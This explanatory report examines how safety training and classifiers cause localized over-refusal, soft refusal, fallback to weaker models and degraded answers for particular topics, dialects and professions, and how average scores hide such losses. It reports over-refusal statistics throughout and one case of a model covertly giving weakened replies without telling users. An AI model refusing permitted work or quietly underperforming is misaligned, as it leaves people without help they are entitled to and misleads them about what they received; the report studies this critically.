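# Localized harm from safety training in language models, and why average scores miss it

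## What safety training changes in a model, and what it can cost

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests or handle them differently. It can also make the model worse for people whose requests are harmless, and the loss can fall on one topic, dialect, language or profession while average scores stay the same. Anthropic, an AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. A revised filter in August cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had known that the first version would block many legitimate users, but chose it to avoid delaying the release.

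In this report, a safety intervention is any step developers take to make a model safer, whether they change the model itself or put a filter around it. A slice is a defined subset of prompts or users, such as questions in Swahili or requests for malware analysis. A local harm is a loss of capability or helpfulness that a safety intervention causes in one slice.

### How a model learns to refuse

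A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, by making it predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pretrained model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably answer questions, and it may continue a dangerous request as readily as it continues a recipe. Developers can intervene even at this stage. Reflection AI, for example, filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of Beam's training text.

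Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers write or collect prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and go on training the model on the pairs. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give the quantity that this training lowers:

$$L(w) = -\frac{\log P_w(a_1 \mid q_1) + \dots + \log P_w(a_n \mid q_n)}{n}$$

Here $q_1$ is the first prompt, $a_1$ is the answer the developers want the model to give, and there are $n$ such pairs. The model's weights are $w$, and $P_w$ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to an answer. The loss $L$ falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the wanted answers. If a prompt asks for bomb instructions and the wanted answer is a refusal, training makes the refusal more likely.

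The formula covers only the listed pairs, but every pair adjusts the same weights, so a training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt can also make it more likely to refuse an unlisted one. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model. The weight changes for harmful prompts were more similar to those that would teach the model to refuse similar-looking harmless prompts than to those that would teach it to answer them.

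Preference tuning uses comparisons between replies instead of example answers. People, or another AI system, pick the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the picks directly, without a reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage of reinforcement learning for models that reason at length before they answer, in which a simple fixed function checks the result. That stage is mostly meant to improve mathematics and coding, but it changes the same weights as the other training stages.

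Refusal training uses these same methods on safety data. For Beam, Reflection AI gave a model its written safety policy and had it draft several reasoned answers to each request. A judge model threw out drafts that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the rest so that the reasoning no longer recited the policy, and Reflection AI then trained the safety model on the results without showing it the policy. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the data at this stage. Reinforcement learning followed, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge passed refusals of harmful requests and failed refusals of harmless ones.

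The reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms compared with the fine-tuned version, but it also lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection AI then trained a final model to imitate both this safety-trained version and another version trained for ability. This recovered most of the lost compliance (up 9.9%) but lost about half of the added refusal (down 4.4%). On the company's own conversational test, the released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

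A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so a document the user didn't write can trigger one. The main model answers whatever the classifier lets through just as it would have without the filter, which fine-tuning does not guarantee. A developer can also change what a classifier flags within weeks, without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

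### The forms a cost can take

The most obvious harm is an open refusal of a request that deserved an answer, which researchers call a false refusal or over-refusal. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that in September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research how the compound saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes in clinical samples. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered the same prompt.

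A soft refusal deflects, hedges or leaves out the substance without openly declining. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, or if it dwells on risks instead of answering the question. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) separates deflection, such as advice to consult a professional, from "degraded assistance", meaning generic guidance with nothing to act on, but its headline rate combines all the forms.

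Soft refusals make automatic counting unreliable. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to six commercial models and compared two ways of counting refusals. A search for typical opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, but two judge models that read the replies agreed that only 20.9% were refusals, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

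A model can also give thinner or wrong answers without refusing. Detecting this requires comparing answer quality, because a count of refusals will miss it. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened replies to some requests about building frontier AI models and did not tell the user. After protests, Anthropic said it would replace the hidden measure with a visible switch to another model, according to Silicon Canals. Fine-tuning can weaken answers by accident, so that the model answers as many requests as before but is wrong more often on one slice of them.

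Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous facts from a model's weights, and this may remove related harmless facts too. Rephrasing a question can sometimes get around a refusal, but it won't bring back a fact the model no longer has.

The last form is fallback, which reroutes a flagged request to a less capable model. When a user sends Opus 5.5 a dual-use biology request, one useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm, Opus 5 answers it instead. Anthropic shows the user a notice and labels the reply. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one flagged message can lower the quality of many later answers, even if no classifier flags them.

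### Measuring false refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of two early benchmarks that shaped how researchers measure the problem, contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Each is worded to resemble something dangerous, such as asking how to kill weeds, how to steal a car in a video game, or where to buy a can of coke. The benchmark also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that complies with everything would otherwise score perfectly. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of them (16 prompts), but that included 13 of the 25 that asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

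Writing prompts by hand doesn't scale, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated it in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write toxic requests in ten categories and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, and the researchers estimated that about 1.8% of them might still be harmful. They also selected a hard subset of around 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on this subset are well above those in ordinary use.

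Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Across successive releases of GPT-3.5-turbo, false refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Both results are now out of date. In the tests that Jordan ran in August 2026, the six commercial models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, too few to tell the models apart. They still refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, the hard part of OR-Bench. Their ranking by refusal rate there was almost the same as on HarmBench, a set of requests that really are harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the most on both (32.8% and 98.4%) and Claude Opus 5 the least (6.2% and 59.7%). These figures count only refusals that the models wrote themselves. For Opus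 5, a classifier stopped a further 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 34.6% of HarmBench prompts, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard.

It is less clear than the correlation of 0.89 suggests that a safer model has to make more false refusals. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.836, but its false refusals were spread unevenly over topics. On average, models falsely refused 16.3% of prompts about hate and discrimination and 3.3% of prompts about illegal activities. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, most of them small and some generations old, and found practically no correlation (−0.032) between refusing benign prompts and producing harmful content.

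Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as safe. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe if it refused toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted harmless replies to toxic prompts as safe, so a model could do well on their measure without refusing anything. In their audit, Airavata did badly on both false refusals (40.7%) and harmful replies (11.7%), while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.8% and 0.16%). So the trade-off looks like a common result of how developers train models to refuse, rather than an unavoidable effect of making them safe.

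### Caused loss, prior gap and widened gap

None of these refusal rates says where a difference between groups came from. Suppose that a model answers questions in standard English and in a regional dialect, and that developers then apply a safety intervention. With invented scores, three quite different histories look like this:

| History | Standard English, before and after | Dialect, before and after | Gap after |
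|---|---|---|---|
| Caused loss | 80, 80 | 70, 64 | 16 |
| Prior gap | 80, 80 | 70, 70 | 10 |
| Widened gap | 80, 88 | 70, 72 | 16 |

Only the caused loss is a local harm. The prior gap may be a serious injustice to dialect speakers, but the safety intervention did not cause it, and undoing the intervention would not help them. In the case of the widened gap, the intervention helped everyone but helped dialect speakers less, so undoing it would leave them worse off. Testing only the finished model shows a 16-point gap in both the first and third cases.

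Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that preference tuning created disparities between English dialects while improving ability in several languages. A new disparity could mean that performance fell on one dialect or that it rose more on another. Distinguishing these cases requires each dialect's scores before and after tuning.

Separating all three requires a before-and-after experiment, which tests the same model on the same prompts with and without the safety intervention. XSTest includes a small one, in which Röttger and colleagues ran Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model with no system prompt and then with a safety prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. They rose from none to 28% on harmless questions set in a safe context, such as a video game or a film, but stayed at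 zero on questions about definitions and historical events. The safety prompt therefore caused a localized loss, though each type of question has only 25 prompts.

Few training experiments cleanly isolate the effect of safety training. The right comparison is a model with the same general tuning but no safety data, since a raw pretrained model differs from the finished one in almost every way. The figures for Beam don't come from such a comparison. The version before reinforcement learning had already gone through safety fine-tuning, so the 10.5% drop excludes any losses from that stage. Safety tasks also made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture, so the other 95% may have contributed to the drop.

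An audit of a finished model is easier to run but can establish less. Auditors often use matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the dialect or the group named. A good audit of this kind can show which feature triggers a refusal, but not when in training the problem arose. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mention Jewish people. They had no copy of the model without safety training for comparison, so the refusals might come from that training or from associations already in the pretraining text. They suspect the later training stages because refusal patterns stay stable within a model family, which is a reasonable but untested inference.

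Records from real use have the same weakness, with a partial exception for classifiers, because a provider's logs can show which layer stopped a request. Of the 1,584 refusals that Jordan counted for Opus 5 over the whole prompt set, 794 came from the classifier. The classifier might have added fewer than 794 refusals, since Opus 5 might have refused some of those prompts itself. Measuring the difference would require sending them again with the classifier off, and for a closed model only the company can do that.

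## How an average hides a loss in one group

Developers usually check how much a safety intervention has degraded a model by comparing its average score on a whole benchmark, or over all traffic, before and after the intervention. That average can hold steady or even rise while the model gets much worse for one group of users, because improvements for other users can offset or outweigh the decline.

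### The arithmetic of an average

Divide a benchmark into slices so that every prompt belongs to exactly one of them. Let $w_k$ be the weight of slice $k$, which is its share of all the prompts, and let $s_k$ be the model's score on that slice. The average score $A$ is the sum of $w_k s_k$ over all slices. As long as the prompts stay the same, so do the weights, and the change in the average is

$$\Delta A = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta s_k$$

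In words, multiply each slice's change by its weight and add up the results. Take a slice that holds 2% of the prompts and falls by 30 points, while the rest of the benchmark gains 1 point:

$$\Delta A = 0.02 \times (-30) + 0.98 \times 1 = -0.60 + 0.98 = +0.38$$

On a benchmark of 10,000 prompts, the model now gets 60 fewer right in the slice and 98 more right elsewhere, so the developer sees a small improvement of 0.38 percentage points. A gain of just over 0.6 percentage points on the other prompts would have offset the loss.

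### Five ways a loss can disappear

Low weight is the simplest of the five. Even if the model went from answering every prompt in the 2% slice correctly to answering none, the average would drop by only 2 points. That drop could be mistaken for chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

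Safety tuning can cause this kind of loss. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models kept their general ability, and the two larger ones refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that merely sound harmful exceeded 20%. If such prompts made up 1% of a benchmark, a 20-point loss on them would lower the average by 0.2 points.

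A benchmark can also contain no prompts from the affected group. Suppose that 3% of a model's traffic is in Swahili and that its score there falls by 40 points. The average across real use drops by 1.2 points, but the loss adds nothing to the change in an English-only benchmark score, and adding more English questions won't reveal it. Such gaps are hard to spot from a benchmark's name. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, and found that fewer than 0.3% of those in MixEval, a benchmark of general ability, test values or alignment.

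With a few items from the slice, the loss may show up but remain too uncertain to act on. Suppose that a slice has 20 prompts and the model's score on them falls from 80% to 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two scores, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of prompts to another. Here it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.143$$

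Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±28 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 58 points. Even that range is optimistic. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests and found that intervals of this type are too narrow when a test has few questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals around a single model's score contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right on a 20-question test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

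Miller advises comparing the two versions of a model prompt by prompt. If the model lost six of the 20 answers and gained none, the comparison narrows the interval to about ±21 points. If it lost eight and gained two, the interval stays near ±29, although the score fell by the same 30 points. Adding prompts is more reliable. Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A benchmark would need 50,000 questions for a 2% slice to contain that many. Many specialised tests are far smaller. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. If a developer reports no significant change on a slice that small, that is little evidence that users lost nothing.

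Gains and losses can also cancel. If two slices each hold 10% of the prompts, and one rises by 15 points while the other falls by 15, the average doesn't move. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a similar pattern after tuning three open models to reduce gender bias. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and the other half supply it. On questions about physical appearance, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 3 points overall. It rose from 68.0% to 88.2% where the text gave the answer, but fell from 57.6% to 43.3% where it didn't, because the tuned model more often picked a person without evidence. Each half had 788 questions, too many for changes this large to be an accident of sampling.

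Averaging over topics also hid this loss. Llama's accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose by an average of 3.7 points across all topics. Mistral 7B's accuracy on physical appearance fell similarly, by 11 points. However, Paraschou and colleagues had tuned the models on gender questions from the same benchmark, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the question format.

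The last way requires the mix of prompts to change, which happens easily when the average comes from real traffic. Suppose that a safety intervention makes a model worse at both ordinary requests and computer security requests, and that many security professionals then stop using it. With invented numbers, the share of requests that the model answers well might look like this:

| | Ordinary requests | Security requests | All requests |
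|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 630 of 700 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| After | 836 of 950 (88%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 856 of 1,000 (85.6%) |

Both groups get worse service, yet the overall rate rises by 7.6 points. The weights have changed, so the formula needs a second term:

$$\Delta A = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta s_k + \sum_k \Delta w_k \, s'_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the old weight and $s'_k$ is the new score. The first sum, −4.4 points, is the harm to the original users. The second, +12 points, comes entirely from the departure of people whose requests the model handled badly. A dashboard that tracks only the total would show the loss of these users as an improvement.

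Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts the best-known example, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the apparent bias against women disappeared in comparisons within each department. Men and women had applied to the departments in different proportions.

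Paraschou and colleagues also describe their result as Simpson's paradox, but the label doesn't fit well. The questions and their weights in the average stayed the same, and scores rose on one half of the questions and fell on the other. If the weights are fixed and scores fall in every group, the average must fall too. A before-and-after experiment on fixed prompts therefore rules out the reversal in the table, but not the other four problems.

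### Measures that cannot register the loss

So far, we have assumed that each slice's score is accurate apart from sampling noise. Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing, and then it shows no change in any slice, however large the slices are.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the main example of a score that can miss this kind of loss. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice pharmacology questions correctly both before and after safety tuning, but the tuned model refuses 30 of the same questions in conversation. The benchmark score would stay the same, although a pharmacist using the model would notice the refusals at once.

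In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two open models multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama-3.1-8B refused a substantial share of the questions, including some that it refused in most of its ten attempts. With the options, it almost never refused, and it was about as accurate on the questions it had usually refused as on those it had never refused. Refusing may be the right response to many of these questions, but the multiple-choice score did not show which ones the model would decline in conversation, and there is no obvious reason why harmless questions would be different.

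The scoring method can add to the problem. Some tests score the answer letter with the highest first-token probability instead of the model's written reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this letter often doesn't match what the model goes on to write, and warned against relying on the method for sensitive topics, where refusals are likely.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging met this problem before chatbots were widely used. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The data set contains unlabelled subsets, and a model may do badly on one of them without this showing in its overall score. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and carry different risks.

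They tried three techniques for finding such subsets. In schema completion, an expert lists the important subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a model that detected hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the cervical region of the hip. Schema completion can't find subclasses that nobody has thought of.

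In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist reviewing chest X-rays in which a model had missed a collapsed lung noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the test images for drains and measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. It was more likely to miss a collapsed lung in the untreated patients, whose lives were in danger. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images, so the treated patients dominated the overall score.

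The third technique, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to group similar images, and people then inspect the groups with high error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in a low-error group showed drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group, which would have given an auditor a strong hint that errors were more common in images without drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the groups barely differed in the features that mattered. Across the experiments, performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%.

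These are prior gaps rather than local harms, because no safety intervention was involved. An average hides them in the same way, however, and the neglected subset also tends to be small. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the equivalent problem in language models. As models grow, they improve mostly on common facts, while failures persist on dialects, specialist fields and low-resource languages (those with little text available for training and testing). Common evaluation methods make these failures hard to see.

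### Micro-average, macro-average and worst-slice score

An obvious response is to change the weights. The usual aggregate score is a micro-average, which counts every prompt equally, so a slice's weight is its share of the prompts. A macro-average counts every slice equally: with $K$ slices, each has a weight of $1/K$, whatever its size. A worst-slice score drops the averaging and reports only the lowest score of any slice. The following invented results show how far apart the three can be:

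| Slice | Prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| Spanish | 700 | 75 | 76 | +1 |
| Swahili | 200 | 70 | 45 | −25 |
| Amharic | 100 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| **Micro-average** | | 79.05 | 79.54 | +0.49 |
| **Macro-average** | | 66.25 | 61.00 | −5.25 |
| **Worst-slice score** | | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The micro-average hides the collapse in Swahili because Swahili has only 2% of the prompts. The macro-average reveals it, but only because the table has few rows. If an analyst split English into 30 school subjects, each up by 1 point, there would be 33 slices and the macro-average would rise by 0.24, even though no user's experience had changed. Opposite changes can cancel in both averages. The macro-average also gives 100 Amharic prompts as much weight as 9,000 English ones, so chance errors in the smallest slices carry through to the average.

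The worst-slice score misses the Swahili loss because Amharic was the worst slice before the intervention and still is. Amharic improved slightly, which makes the model look better for the people it serves worst. A safety intervention could push every other language down to 43 without lowering this score. A developer could detect local harm better by reporting the largest fall in any slice, which is 25 points here. That figure requires scores from before the intervention, and chance can inflate it when slices are small. None of these summaries can reveal a loss inside a slice, such as Llama's on the unanswerable questions about physical appearance.

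For measures more complicated than accuracy, the order of the calculation also matters. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model can do better on the average of its scores on individual examples but worse on the same measure computed once over the whole data set.

The weights matter more for some questions than for others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew sets of 1,000 questions with different mixes of subjects and found that a model's accuracy in English varied by 3.4 points on average, far more than the 0.38-point gain in the first example. It also found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined users' votes between chatbots. No Claude model ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

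Rankings of whole models are often stable, even though an average can hide a loss in one group. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only questions that showed little sign of favouring one family of models over another. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed, and on most of the benchmarks the reversals in excess of chance were mainly between nearly tied models. This is reassuring for someone choosing the best general model, but much less so for a Swahili speaker, because if 2% of the prompts are in Swahili, a model can lose 25 points on them and keep its place in the ranking.

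### Slices chosen to look bad

Anyone can divide test results until some slice looks bad. A slice made up of all the model's failures, for example, will score zero. Slices chosen without regard to the results can also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 slices before and after an intervention, using 20 fresh prompts per slice each time, and the model's true accuracy stays at 80% on every slice. By chance alone, the worst-looking slice will typically appear to fall by about 30 points, the same fall as in the earlier example of 20 prompts. A fall of that size would be worth following up if the developer had tested only that slice, but it is almost no evidence of harm when it is the largest of 100.

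The objection therefore applies to slices that someone chooses after seeing the results. It is much weaker for a slice defined beforehand by a feature of the prompt or the user, such as the language of the question. It is also weak when a loss recurs on new prompts, because a chance fall will mostly vanish on a second test. Statistical corrections for testing many slices reduce the remaining false alarms.

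Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, followed part of this advice with medical images. Their program learned to form 15 groups on one set of images. They then measured a classifier's accuracy on a separate set and checked whether the images in each group shared recognisable features. This method found larger gaps than the usual comparisons by age, sex and other recorded traits. In one group of 738 skin lesions, the classifier was right only 5% of the time.

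That figure calls for caution because the program formed its groups partly from the classifier's own predictions. Since 721 of the 738 lesions were benign, the group may consist largely of false alarms, which is close to the sceptic's objection. Using separate data reduces the risk of a fluke, but it doesn't correct a grouping rule that already includes the model's mistakes.

Groups can also overlap, so a real loss can be attributed to the wrong one. If most Swahili prompts in a test are about medicine, a fall in the Swahili score may come from new refusals of medical questions in every language. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* addressed this problem in breast X-rays by accounting for race, age, tissue density and type of abnormality together. A distorted tissue pattern still raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality,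 but race was not significantly associated with misses.

Even a real gap may not matter much. On the bone X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall, and judged the gap unlikely to be clinically relevant because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. They found a gap of similar size for untreated collapsed lungs but considered it far more concerning because a missed case could kill the patient.

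## Why the damage falls on some topics and speakers and not others

An average could hide a loss in any subset of requests, but the losses researchers have found tend to fall on minority dialects, mentions of minority groups, requests that contain alarming words, and professions that work close to something dangerous. There are five main explanations, and more than one may apply to the same refusal. Where researchers have tried a repair, the result also tests the explanation, because weakening a real cause should reduce the damage.

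### Labels that follow the speaker or the group

Safety classifiers and reward models usually learn from examples labelled by people. If the labels are wrong more often for one group of speakers, the model learns that error too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. In one collection, the label "offensive" correlated at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on that collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the dialect (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because most tweets in the collection were labelled offensive, so flagging a tweet usually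 matched its label.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore had new workers label 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its likely dialect and a reminder that this might indicate the author's race. With this information, the share of ratings that marked tweets in African American English as offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the workers were told about the speaker, although some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study led by Sap, found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

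A model can learn a misleading pattern even when every training label is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a sample were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The classifier could therefore reduce its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. It could not do the same with "feminist", which was equally common in toxic comments and in comments overall.

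Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. This reduced the differences in false alarm rate between identity terms by 29% and barely changed performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages made the differences slightly larger. The imbalance therefore caused part of the problem, but most of the variation between terms remained.

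Preference tuning could pass on a similar error. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, into African American English. All 17 reward models tested picked the better reply less often after translation, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The errors can also leave dialect speakers with less protection. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored a reply that disclosed the PIN higher in dialect.

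All 17 models also scored mainstream wording above the machine-translated dialect. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, only six models scored mainstream English clearly higher, while nine scored the dialect clearly higher. The dialect's lower scores in the first test may therefore be partly due to awkward machine translation, which dialect speakers had rated only moderately natural. The second test also had a weakness, because its texts weren't replies to any prompt.

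It is less clear how far biased labels explain refusals by today's chatbots. The classifiers that Sap and Dixon studied were small models that only labeled text. The detoxification experiments in the next section test more directly whether a text generator inherits such errors. Biased labels also can't explain why a model would refuse to say how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task that hardly any annotator would call toxic.

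### Refusal that spreads to similar prompts

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on faulty labels: refusal spreads from one prompt to another through the weights they share. The mechanism is easiest to see with a single output. Let $z(x)$ be the score that the model gives to opening its answer to prompt $x$ with a refusal. Suppose that $x$ is harmful and the wanted answer is a refusal. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

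$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z(x)} \, \nabla_\theta z(x)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ lists how much the score would change if each weight moved slightly. The effect on a different prompt $x'$ is, to first order (ignoring terms in $\eta^2$ and above),

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \nabla_\theta z(x') \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z(x)} \, \big[\nabla_\theta z(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta z(x)\big]$$

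The term in square brackets is the kernel, $K(x', x)$. It measures how much the model's responses to the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A higher refusal score on $x$ lowers the loss, so $\partial L / \partial z(x)$ is negative. If the kernel is positive, the step also raises the refusal score on $x'$, even though $x'$ was not in the training data; if the kernel is zero, that score does not change.

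A real model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel is an enormous matrix. Lu and colleagues considered only the first token of the answer, because earlier research had found that it largely determines whether the model refuses. They estimated the overall size of the matrix and divided it by its size when a prompt is paired with itself. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 that merely look harmful and 25 ordinary ones, and found particularly strong coupling between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes. The coupling stayed strong throughout safety fine-tuning, so the training never taught the model to separate the two groups.

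Refusals of these lookalikes followed the same pattern, though rates varied widely from the headline figure of over 20%. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refused about 6% of such prompts in one benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B refused about 66% in another, OR-Bench. Partway through training, a smaller Qwen model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

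The size of a matrix has no sign, so strong coupling shows that training on one prompt will affect the other, but not in which direction. Chen and colleagues supply the direction. They define a margin $m$, which is the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt minus the log-probability of answering it. A training step on harmful prompts changes this margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta \, \bar g \cdot (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}})$$

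where $\bar g$ is the combined loss gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients that would come from training the model to refuse or to answer the harmless one. As the first section described, they found that $\bar g$ overlaps more with $g_{\text{refuse}}$. The harmful examples therefore tend to push the model towards refusing the harmless prompt, even if the training data also contain that prompt with a helpful answer.

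Pictures of the models' internal states fit this account. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them at layer 13, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in later layers. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found that prompts which models tend to refuse wrongly often lie near the boundary between safe and harmful ones, and that the layout differs between English and Chinese. Refused requests in security work also cluster together, as the section on real use describes. These pictures compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they are suggestive at best.

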